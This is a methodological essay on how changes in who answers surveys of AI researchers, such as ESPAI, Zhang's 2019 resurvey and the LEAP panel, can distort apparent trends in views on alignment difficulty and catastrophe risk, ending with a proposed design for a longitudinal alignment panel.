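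In election polls, people's willingness to answer can depend on which candidate they support. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, most polls showed large swings between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, especially around their first debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) re-examined these swings using a very large panel of people who answered through their Xbox consoles. The mix of people who chose to answer changed more in response to events than voting intentions did. When the news was bad for a candidate, that candidate's supporters became less inclined to take part, which made the candidate appear to lose support. Adjusting for party, ideology and past vote removed these false swings, but the usual adjustment for demographic characteristics did not.

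In surveys about alignment, that result is a reason to be cautious about relying on employer and citation counts, the kind of characteristics ESPAI could compare. An equivalent of party identification might be a person's estimate in an earlier round, or how much they had already thought about alignment.

ESPAI's answering ratio might also change from year to year. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered critics who thought the survey's questions leaned towards alarm. Wording that stays the same in every round can't produce a trend, but potential respondents can learn from such articles what a vaguely worded invitation leaves out. AI Impacts accepts that some people recognise the survey, but points out that in 2016, when few could have done so, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same 5%. That is reassuring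 about the median, though less so about the mean or the share above 10%.

The ratio could move quickly in the autumn of 2026. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after Coxon's resignation. Two months after the resignation, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

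To interpret that majority, we need to know who was invited, how many replied, and what the invitation said. If true support were 45% and supporters were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey would report 55%. After weeks of headlines, researchers who wanted a slowdown may well have been more willing to reply than those who were tired of the subject. Sandle's broader point, that unease now extends beyond a small group of safety campaigners, is less vulnerable to this bias. If campaigners were a tenth of researchers and the only ones in favour, they would have to be nine times as likely as everyone else to reply to make up half the sample. That is hard to imagine for a survey sent to a fixed list under a neutral title, though less so for an open link that campaigners pass to one another.

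Support for a slowdown is also only an indirect measure of how difficult someone thinks alignment is. A researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks while thinking alignment is quite manageable, and another might think alignment is nearly impossible but oppose a slowdown because they expect rival countries to ignore it.

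## How much of the movement in past surveys could be composition?

The share of ESPAI respondents who called Russell's problem "much harder" than other problems in AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 26% in 2022, then slipped to 21% in 2023. These three numbers are the closest thing to a record of how researchers' views of alignment's difficulty have moved. Grace and colleagues also repeated several related questions, and the answers did not all move the same way:

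| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is "much harder" than others in AI | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| Society should give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Extremely good long-run outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean probability | | 14% | 9% |
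| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

A fourth round followed in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no figures for difficulty or bad outcomes, so the series above stops at 2023.

### Could newcomers explain the rise in "much harder"?

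The 17-point rise is too big to be sampling noise. In 2023, 1,322 people answered the question about the importance of Russell's problem and 1,329 answered the one about priority for safety research. Those add up to almost exactly the 2,650 people who finished the questionnaire, so the software seems to have given each finisher one topic or the other. The priority question got 263 answers in 2022 and 167 in 2016. If Russell's questions got about as many, the margin of error on the rise is roughly 7 points. The margin on the later fall, from 26% to 21%, is about 6 points, so that fall could easily be chance.

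Now suppose that nobody who was publishing in 2016 had changed their mind by 2022, and that the authors who stayed were typical of the 2016 pool. Then 9% of the stayers would still have said "much harder", and

> 26% = (stayer share × 9%) + (entrant share × entrants' figure)

If entrants were half of the 2022 pool, 43% of them must have said "much harder" to bring the overall figure to 26%. If they were 80%, about 30% would have been enough. If they were less than about 19%, they could not have raised the figure that high even if all of them had said "much harder".

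The realistic share of entrants depends on how fast the pool of authors grew, which can be roughly estimated from the sizes of the invitation lists. In 2022 Grace's team wrote to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17% of those contacted, responded. That half therefore held about 4,300 people, and the whole pool about 8,700. AI Impacts describes the 2016 response rate as "somewhat higher" than the 15% of 2023, so with 352 respondents, the 2016 list held at most about 2,350 people. If that list covered everyone the organisers could reach at the same two conferences, the pool grew at least 3.7-fold in six years.

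Even if every author from the 2016 list had still been publishing there, 73% of the 2022 pool would have been new. That minimum assumes the lowest possible response rate for 2016. At a 20% response rate, it would be 80%. Some of the 2016 authors must have left, which would make the new share larger. If, for example, 44% of them remained (the share of 2021's computer-science preprint authors who were still posting in 2025, in the count described earlier), 91% of the pool would be new at a 20% response rate.

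| Entrants' share of the 2022 pool | Entrants who would have to say "much harder" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43% |
| 73% | 32% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 91% | 28% |

So composition could account for the entire rise with a realistic amount of turnover. This also means we can learn very little from the average about whether anyone changed their mind. If 80% of respondents are entrants, the overall figure is only 3.4 points higher when the stayers move from 9% to 26% than when they stay at 9%. Almost all of the 2022 figure comes from people who were not on the 2016 list, many of whom probably had no opinion on the subject in 2016.

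Whether composition explains the rise depends on how much the generations differ. If it does, about 30% of entrants and 9% of stayers say "much harder", so the odds of that answer are 4.4 times as high among entrants. The published breakdowns by seniority all show much smaller gaps. People newer to their field were about 7 percentage points more likely than the rest to put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, an odds ratio of 1.3. People who had started a PhD by 2013, who are probably the best stand-in for the 2016 pool, were almost exactly as worried as everyone else.

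If the ratio of 1.3 also held for difficulty, and entrants were 80% of the pool, then about 22% of stayers and 27% of entrants would have said "much harder" in 2022. The stayers' own change would account for 13 points of the rise and entrants would add 0.8 × 5 = 4, so composition would have caused about a quarter of it. This is a guess, because the gap comes from a different question, but the gap would have to be far wider for composition to explain most of the rise.

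The figure for safety research raises the same problem. If stayers had remained at 49%, entrants would have needed to reach 73% to produce the 2022 result. A new generation with a different general attitude would shift the answers to several questions at once, so their simultaneous movement doesn't prove that researchers changed their minds.

### Real updating, or an easier AI?

Another explanation is that people already in the field became more pessimistic about alignment. If the share of them answering "much harder" rose as much as the average did, from 9% to 26%, then at least 17 of every 91 who had not given that answer in 2016, or just under one in five, must have switched to it. That is plausible over six years, especially since even a move from "harder" to "much harder" would count.

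The other possibility is that the rest of AI became easier, which would raise a difficulty rating made "compared to other problems in AI". ESPAI's own forecasts don't fit this explanation very well, though it is plausible for a period of fast progress.

Between 2016 and 2022, the share saying "much harder" nearly tripled, but respondents' forecasts for the rest of AI barely improved. The date for machines that outdo people at every task moved by one year. Of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace's team asked about in 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. The share who said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it also fell, from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022.

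Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts did shift sharply. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the dates for 21 of 32 narrower tasks also moved earlier. That should have made alignment look harder by comparison, but the share of respondents who said it was harder fell or stayed level.

One defence of the relative explanation is that a forecast date gets closer even if it doesn't change. Human-level machines were forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so a respondent might reasonably have felt that the rest of AI had less far to go. Dates are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a hard problem can be solved soon if enough money goes into it. The forecasts, like everything else in ESPAI, also come from a changing set of respondents. Still, the relative explanation predicts the wrong pattern in both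 periods and seems the weakest of the three.

Composition could explain all of the rise from 2016 to 2022, and it plausibly explains part of it. Changes of view among established researchers probably explain more of the rise, but no published figure shows those changes directly.

### The fall in expected catastrophe from 2022 to 2023

The second movement is in the opposite direction. Over fourteen months, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or higher fell from 48% to 38%. The 10-point drop in that share has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

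The median stayed at 5% throughout, but in 2022 it came close to being 10%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero and 48% gave it at least 10%. If another 3 in every 100 respondents had answered 10% or more, the 2022 median would have been 10%, and the next survey would have appeared to halve it. AI Impacts later described answers on existential risk as "similar" after the survey widened its pool of authors, which is fair for the medians but not for the mean.

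Several things changed between the rounds besides opinion.

ESPAI expanded from surveying authors at two venues to surveying authors at six, and this is the change that Grace and colleagues checked. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues report that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. In their table of dates for 38 milestones, the two groups differ by less than 0.6 years on 35, and by about three months on when machines will outdo people at every task. The largest gap, 6.3 years, is on the full automation of all occupations, which respondents put 93 years away.

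That settles the question for dates, but the table doesn't cover bad outcomes or difficulty, where the only evidence is the general statement. A calculation fills most of that gap. If authors from the original venues had still averaged 14% in 2023, authors from the new venues must have averaged about 2% to bring the whole sample down to 9%. Likewise, if 48% of the original group had still given at least 10%, only 24% of the new group could have done so. Comparing one group with a full sample that contains it shrinks the difference, but means of 14% and 9% would still be hard to describe as "very similar". An effect of the added venues is therefore almost ruled out.

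The check can't detect turnover inside the original venues, because it compares two sets of people from the same year. Each round invites people who published at the listed conferences the year before, so the group invited could have changed between rounds even if the list stayed the same.

If 60% of the 2022 authors hadn't published there the year before, and nobody changed their mind, the entrants would have to average less than 6% to explain the drop in the mean from 14%. The published seniority figures show no gap that large, and even its direction depends on how seniority is measured. People with fewer years in the field are slightly more worried, but those with fewer citations are slightly less so. Among people with at least 100 citations, 62.3% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of everyone. Turnover probably moved the mean by a point or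 so at most, in either direction.

Women were the one group that expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so a larger share of women could help explain why the mean probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell. But women were only about 6.6% of the 2023 respondents. Even if there had been no women in 2022 and every woman in 2023 had answered 0%, the mean would have dropped by less than a percentage point.

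People who gave up partway through the survey are a more serious problem. Only 73% of respondents finished the questionnaire in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants answered the question about long-run outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly relaxed about AI, the 2022 average was too high and some of the fall is an artefact of their dropping out.

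Even if all 179 missing people would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 14 × 559/738 = 10.6%, still above 9%, so giving up can't explain the whole fall in the mean. It could just about explain the whole fall in the share giving at least 10%, but only if that share would have been as low as 7% among the missing people, compared with 48% among those who answered. A more moderate assumption is that the missing people were half as worried, with a mean of 7% and 24% of them giving at least 10%. The corrected 2022 figures would then be 12.3% and 42%. That would remove about a third of the fall in the mean and more than half of the fall in the share.

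Who chose to start the survey may also have changed. The fall from 48% to 38% is a 1.5-fold change in odds, so it could be due entirely to who replied if people who saw a high risk were 1.5 times as likely to reply, relative to everyone else, in 2022 as in 2023. There is no particular reason to believe this happened, since the second round followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, which could have attracted worried researchers as easily as others. But a ratio of 1.5 is about as large as the differences in response that Grace's team found between demographic groups, and the published data can't rule it out.

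Changes in the composition of the sample, such as different conferences or younger authors, are therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. Changes in who responded and who continued through the survey probably contributed something. The rest would be a real fall in researchers' estimates, which might surprise readers who expected a year of startling chatbots to make researchers more fearful.

By contrast, changes in who responded cannot explain the 13-year jump in the forecasts over the same months. The added venues account for a few months of it. Region matters more, since in 2023 people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than everybody else. But a combined forecast that averages two groups' curves must reach 50% somewhere between the dates when each group's own curve does. If the gap was the same in 2022, replacing everyone educated elsewhere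 with people educated in Asia would have moved the date by at most 11 years. The real change in the mix over one year must have been far smaller.

### What the public data could add

Reweighting the later rounds to match the earlier ones would be better than only bounding the effects of composition, and some of the data needed is public. Grace's team has released anonymised answers for 2022 and 2023, and the published comparisons cover respondents' region of undergraduate study in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

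Reweighting the 2023 respondents by sector or by where they were educated would not change their median probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% in both industry and academia, and 5% for people educated in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. When every group has the same median, at least half of the weighted answers are at or below it and at least half are at or above it, whatever the weights. Reweighting could change the mean and the share of answers above 10%, but Grace and colleagues don't break those down by region or sector.

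The effect of seniority is harder to estimate. Region is available for at least 1,609 of the people who forecast human-level machines in 2023, but the paper's comparison by citation count uses only 229 of them. That is almost exactly the number one would expect if citations were known only for the 369 respondents whom Grace's team looked up to check for non-response bias. The same check included the year people started their PhD. The seniority breakdowns therefore probably describe a few hundred people, and a 7-point difference between newer and older researchers could be noise.

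An obvious way to test why "much harder" answers rose is to look at researchers who were already active in 2016, but the sample is small. If the rise came from changes in who was surveyed, these researchers should still choose that answer about 9% of the time. If established researchers changed their minds, the figure should be near the 2023 average of 21%. About 170 of the 369 respondents probably received the difficulty question. If a third of those had started their PhD by 2013, the first explanation predicts that about five of them said "much harder", and the second predicts about twelve. A result near five or twelve would be suggestive, but one in the middle would not help tell the explanations apart. Some of these researchers will also have come to AI from another subject after 2016, so they would be new entrants even though they started their PhD by 2013.

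Published reanalyses have concentrated on other things, and nobody seems to have reweighted the answers to the difficulty question. Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, is about the forecasts of when AI will reach its milestones. In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun published a reanalysis of the 2023 round on the AI Impacts blog, with new charts and open-source code that should make it much easier for others to reweight the answers.

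Comparing only the people who answered both rounds wouldn't help much either. Even if all 352 respondents from 2016 had still been publishing at NeurIPS and ICML, Grace's team would have invited only about half of them in 2022, because it invited a random half of the researchers publishing there. At a 17% response rate, about 30 would have replied. Fewer than half of the respondents in each round rated the difficulty of Russell's problem, so perhaps five people rated it twice. People who answer one survey are more likely to answer the next, but even double that number is only ten. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that deliberately went back to some of the 2016 respondents, which is a far better way to get a matched sample than relying on chance overlap.

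## What do surveys that follow the same people show?

Experts now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did a few years ago, but this doesn't necessarily mean that individual experts changed their minds, because a survey can reach different people each time. ESPAI's 2022 round, for example, put the old questions to what Grace (2022) called "a mostly-new set of humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites ESPAI's 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 as evidence that expert forecasts "have shifted substantially". That may well be right, since the jump looks too large for a change of respondents to explain.

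At least two studies have surveyed the same experts again, one after three years and the other after nine months, but neither included a question about how hard alignment is.

### The 2016 respondents, three years later

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI round. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to a usable 2016 forecast of human-level AI. Zhang's team also surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts.

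| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples (2016 respondents, then new authors) | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered both times | 2062 | 2076 |

(ESPAI's own figure for 2016 is 2061. Zhang's team got 2058 by combining the same forecasts in a different way.)

The separate samples suggest that opinion did not change, while the matched group gave a date 14 years later than before. This difference is not clear evidence that turnover hid a change of mind, because the two samples answered different questions in 2019. The 49 matched respondents saw the 2016 definition again, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new authors were asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet, so the new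 authors would probably have given a date later than 2060 under the old definition.

The matched group is also small. If nobody's view had changed, chance would still produce a shift this large about one time in ten. The 49 people also answered two different kinds of question, and the two groups moved in opposite directions. In both years, 27 of them said how many years it would take to reach a given probability of human-level AI, and the other 22 said how likely it was within a given number of years. Among the 27, the median time to a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, while unchanged views would have given about 44 because three years had passed. Among the 22, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, while unchanged views would have given slightly more than 22% because the 40 years now ended later. Only the second change was statistically significant, so the 14-year delay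 seems to come from the answers of 22 people.

The new authors and the matched group also differed on narrower milestones. For 13 of 18 milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the new authors expected AI to succeed sooner than the 2016 respondents had. This was despite Zhang's team making the question harder by asking when AI would achieve each milestone publicly, instead of when it would become feasible. The 41 matched people who forecast milestones showed no such shift. Where the team could compare their raw answers, they predicted longer waits in 2019 than in 2016.

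The harder wording may explain the longer predicted waits, but the new authors answered the same wording and still gave earlier dates. The new authors seem to have been more optimistic about AI progress, while the returning authors kept their old views. With fewer than ten matched pairs for each milestone, this is only suggestive.

### Splitting a real change into stayers, entrants and leavers

Zhang's team also repeated ESPAI's question about five long-run outcomes. Scoring the outcomes from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and weighting each score by the probability the respondent gave it produces one number per person. The average for all respondents rose from 0.515 in 2016 to 0.605 in 2019. Among the 68 people who answered both times, it went from 0.478 to 0.472.

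Those four numbers are enough to work out the contributions of stayers, entrants and leavers. The entrants' contribution is the overall mean in round 2 minus the stayers' mean in the same round. The leavers' contribution is the same difference in round 1, with a minus sign:

> stayers: 0.472 − 0.478 = −0.006
>
> entrants: 0.605 − 0.472 = +0.133
>
> leavers: −(0.515 − 0.478) = −0.037
>
> total: +0.090

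There is weak evidence that the average became more optimistic because the newcomers of 2019 were more optimistic, while the researchers who stayed did not change their minds. The margin of error on the stayers' change is about ±0.18, twice the total change, and the total change could itself be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Zhang's team found no significant difference between answers given under the old definition and the new one. But every stayer saw the old definition and every newcomer saw the new one, so no test on these data could separate the effect of the wording from differences between the two groups. The score is also a poor measure of views on alignment, because it can rise when someone expects more prosperity but no less catastrophe.

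### LEAP after nine months

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). The panel is larger than Zhang's matched group and answers questions far more often. The organisers sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and recruited 339 of them (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy), along with 60 superforecasters. They plan to continue the surveys until 2028.

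In the first round, in summer 2025, panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards), Level 8 a "technology of the century" (such as electricity) and Level 9 a "technology of the millennium" (such as agriculture). Each panellist spread their probability over the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

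The organisers repeated the question in the eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

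The table includes 264 experts and superforecasters. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The large rises and large falls nearly cancel. Suppose that the 15% of people whose estimates rose by more than a point and the 11% whose estimates fell by more than a point all moved by 1.5 points. The risers would lift the overall average by 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 and the fallers would lower it by 0.11 × 1.5 = 0.165, for a net rise of 0.06. The average for all 264 people rose by roughly 0.24, so most of the rise would then have come from people whose estimates changed by a point or less.

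One point is a wide margin on this scale, since it separates credit cards from electricity. The level each person thought most likely changed more visibly. The share of matched experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them switched their top choice. Some of those who switched may hardly have changed their view. For example, someone who goes from 41% on Level 7 and 39% on Level 8 to the reverse has a new top choice after moving only two percentage points.

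The rise among experts is probably real. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the 15% and 11% figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. At least 204 of the 264 people are experts, since at most 60 are superforecasters, so the margin of error on the experts' average change is about ±0.12 points. Such a small shift is detectable because a panel survey compares each person's answer with their own earlier one, so lasting differences between enthusiasts and sceptics cancel out.

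Some of the change in individual answers must be noise, since few people would give exactly the same probabilities if asked the same question twice. Noise raises some answers and lowers others, so it inflates both the 15% and the 11% without moving the average much.

LEAP may eventually show how the same people's answers change on a question closer to alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round after this one, which included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The organisers would have to ask that question again, and the answers would still mix worry about alignment with worry about misuse.

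### Public statements as an informal panel

Researchers' own announcements provide the evidence that individuals change their minds about alignment itself. Dated statements by the same person can be compared over time, a little like answers to an informal panel survey.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%.

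The passage of time explains very little of this. The September figures leave 11 percentage points for the second and third years, or about 5.5 a year, so moving the one-year window forward by ten weeks should have raised the estimate only from 4% to about 4.3%. The rise also doesn't show that alignment had come to look harder. The September statement gave two reasons for worry, the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the "continued difficulty of alignment", and the word "continued" suggests that only capabilities had changed.

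In November Christiano also gave something close to a difficulty estimate. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the summary of a podcast interview, reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The September statement has no equivalent figure. Christiano had also warned in September that the percentages did not come from a model that produces "precise or stable estimates".

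Earlier in the year, the best-known updates went the other way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso saw alignment as less difficult because AI has improved gradually, so developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes.

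Other researchers Transformer quoted were more cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than expected, which also suggests that alignment is easier than previously thought. But Greenblatt, Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, all thought the hardest part, supervising systems smarter than people, was still to come.

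A reader who collected such statements in January would have concluded that researchers were becoming less worried, while one who collected them in November would have concluded that they were becoming more worried. The two collections contain mostly different people, so this is another composition effect. Journalists and the researchers themselves determined who was included. Hubinger is in both collections but gave no probability in the early remarks to compare with September's estimate that extinction within a decade is more than 10% likely.

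People who publish an update are not typical, because hardly anyone writes a post to say their views haven't changed. In LEAP, 26% of the matched experts and superforecasters moved by more than a point. If only they had published, everyone would have seemed to change their views, 58% upward and 42% downward, and readers would have heard nothing from the 74% who moved less. People also often make a statement when they change jobs, as Christiano and Garriga-Alonso did, and people who change jobs may have changed their views more than most.

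Published updates also influence one another. Häggström (2026) says in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, published the day after Christiano's interview, that the interview reinforced an update already under way. If several people revise their estimates after hearing the same interview, their posts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

Even a large change in one person's estimate barely changes a field's average. If Dalrymple is one of about 600 technical researchers, a 40-point drop in one estimate lowers their mean by less than 0.07 points.

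### Members who drop out

LEAP recruited 399 experts and superforecasters, and 264 of them (66%) answered the impact question both times. That is far better than Zhang's 84 replies from 352 people (24%), but it still leaves out a third of the panel.

Most of the missing people may only have skipped a round. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered, or 84% of those recruited. If 84% answered each round and absences were random, about 71% would answer both of any two rounds, not far above 66%. But the same busy people probably miss several rounds, so more of the missing people could have left permanently than this calculation suggests.

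In that second round, 88% of economists responded, compared with 83% of computer scientists, 82% of policy staff and 75% of people in industry. The uneven response probably had little effect on the forecasts, because the organisers found few differences between the four groups' predictions.

Departures related to opinion would matter more. If all 60 superforecasters answered both times, 204 experts did and 135 did not. Those 135 would need to have lowered their expected level by an average of 0.3 points to cancel the 0.2-point rise among the other experts. That would be surprising, but the matched results don't rule it out.

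In Zhang's study, researchers educated in Asia, who tend to expect human-level AI sooner, were more likely to drop out. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. This may be why the 49 matched people already forecast a later date in 2016 than the whole sample did, 2062 against 2058. The study still fairly measures how those 49 people's forecasts changed, but the forecasts of people educated in Asia might have changed differently.

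### Repeated questions and an ageing panel

Answering one survey can affect how people answer the next, which survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. Someone who was asked to put a number on AI's impact may start to follow the subject more closely and change their mind as a result. Someone else may remember their first number and repeat it to be consistent. A panel could therefore show more or less change than the wider field.

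Conditioning was probably negligible in Zhang's study because its questionnaires were three years apart. But LEAP's most regular members had already answered seven rounds when the impact question was repeated. The organisers had also published the first three rounds' results in November 2025, so members could see how the typical expert had answered. Between the two rounds that asked the impact question, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17. Superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' published view, or both groups may have reacted to the same advances in AI. Comparing the same members' answers can't distinguish these explanations, because every member could have read the report.

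Hadshar describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts in four stages over four months. Changing participants' minds was part of the design, and the organisers rewarded them for writing persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. The change between a participant's first and last forecasts partly reflects how persuasive the others were, so it is a poor guide to how opinion was moving outside the tournament.

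A fixed panel also covers a shrinking share of the field as new people join. At the 26% annual growth in McAleese's headcount, a panel that included everyone in the field on its first day would cover 79% of it after one year and 50% after three, even if no member left.

Zhang's two samples differed in age. The people who replied for a second time had started their PhDs in about 2007 on average. The typical member of the new sample had finished a first degree in about 2009, and a third of that sample were still working on a PhD. Even if every member of the older group had replied, their average would no longer have been an estimate of what conference authors thought in 2019.

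### What economists learned from a changing panel

Economists have dealt with the same problems for decades in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Almost 450 people contributed to it between late 1968 and early 2021, each giving an average of 19 quarterly forecasts out of a possible 210. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that people also leave and return in several other surveys of forecasters.

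When the organisers don't know why people come and go, Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters over time instead of the average. If a reader needs one summary line, they suggest computing it from a sub-panel with fixed membership. This removes composition effects, but the sub-panel shrinks quickly. In 2020, 49 people took part in the American survey at least once and gave 151 of a possible 196 forecasts, or 77%. If absences were random, only about 17 of the 49 would have answered in all four quarters.

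Another approach is a *worst-case bound*, which fills every gap with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest. With ESPAI's 15% response rate, this gave a range of 6% to 91%. The width of the range is the share of answers missing times the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. If nobody would forecast inflation outside 0% to 4%, the bound for the average of the 49 in 2020 is 0.23 × 4, or about 0.9 points wide.

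A probability of catastrophe can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the same 23% of missing answers would leave a 23-point range for the whole panel's average. A comparison between two rounds is affected by missing answers in both. If 23% of the panel were missing each time, the average among those who answered would have to fall by about 30 points to guarantee that the whole panel's average had fallen (0.77 × 30 is about 23). No survey of AI researchers has recorded a change that large.

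To get a narrower range, analysts need an assumption about the missing people. A mild one is that someone who said 40% before an absence and 30% afterwards would have said something in between. Capistrán and Timmermann use a more elaborate version. They treat each forecast as the person's underlying view plus noise, and let the view drift a little each quarter. They estimate the noise and the rate of drift from the forecasts a person did give, then fill in the missing quarters. This works for people who come back, but there are no later answers to use when somebody leaves for good, and in a survey about alignment those people's views would be the most interesting.

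Johnson and colleagues warn that filling in missing responses with a simple rule of thumb can cause the same artificial jumps as averaging the answers of whoever responds.

Capistrán and Timmermann got their best results from a much simpler method, which corrects the average without adjusting for changes in the panel. They compare past averages with actual outcomes, estimate how far off the average tends to be, and adjust the newest one accordingly. The corrected average improved on the simple average for about half of the 14 economic series they studied. The method needs a long record of outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and nobody has one for the difficulty of alignment.

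## How should a panel on alignment difficulty be designed?

No survey has yet asked the same alignment researchers every year how hard they think alignment is. A small team could run one with an annual fifteen-minute questionnaire. Most of the work would be deciding whom to invite, because the results can only describe people who had a chance to take part.

### Building the list

The team should first write a rule for who counts as an alignment researcher and publish it before sending invitations. An outsider should be able to apply the rule and arrive at nearly the same list of people. For example, people might qualify if they have written two alignment papers in the past three years at a named set of venues, or if they hold a research job at an organisation on a published list. New organisations open every year, so the rule also has to cover how they get onto the list (perhaps once they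 employ three people who already qualify as authors). These thresholds are arbitrary, but that does little harm if they stay fixed. Lowering one in the third year would bring in people with different views and shift the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

Author lists and staff lists each leave out people who appear on the other, so the team needs both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how LEAP's organisers drew computer scientists from citation rankings and top-rated conference papers, and industry and policy experts mainly from the staff of companies and institutions. They started with 1,773 names and later expanded the list to 4,013 to get enough respondents. They still weighted the answers to match the first list, so the expansion did not change the population they were trying to describe.

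The first questionnaire should record each person's training, employer, previous field, and the dates of their first alignment paper, fellowship and job. Any of these dates could count as entry to the field, and they can be years apart, so analysts should be able to check whether the choice affects the results. The panel should record both the employer given on the recruitment list and the one each person reports. LEAP's organisers sort people by the job they report on joining, but set their weighting targets using the category under which they first found each person, because they know nothing else about people who never reply.

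### What happens each year

Every year the team should reapply the same rule and send a questionnaire to everyone who has ever answered, including people who have left the field, and to a sample of people who have newly qualified. The answers of those who have left would no longer count towards the field's average, but they could show whether people leave because they have changed their minds.

Large panels often remove members who stop responding. According to *A Longitudinal Framework for Predicting Nonresponse in Panel Surveys* (2019), the GESIS Panel, a German survey panel, removes anyone who misses three rounds in a row. In a small field, a rule like that could remove most of the people who had given up on the problem. Even a few departures can affect a panel's results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, interviewed 23 people in 2023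 and 19 in 2026. The only two collection researchers dropped out before the third round, and one of them had been among the strongest critics of AI. The study warns that resistance to AI may have seemed to soften partly because those two had left.

The team should also hold back a random part of the first list. With 1,500 names, it might invite 1,000 in the first year and keep 500 for later rounds. Statisticians call the people added later a *refreshment sample*. Holding names back makes the early estimates somewhat less precise, but it later provides the only good check on whether dropouts have distorted the results.

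Many official surveys replace members on a schedule. *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Cantwell) describes this as a compromise between keeping everybody and drawing an independent sample each time, which spares respondents from answering questionnaires indefinitely. An alignment panel would soon run out of replacements, and one short questionnaire a year is a light burden, so members should stay for as long as they are willing.

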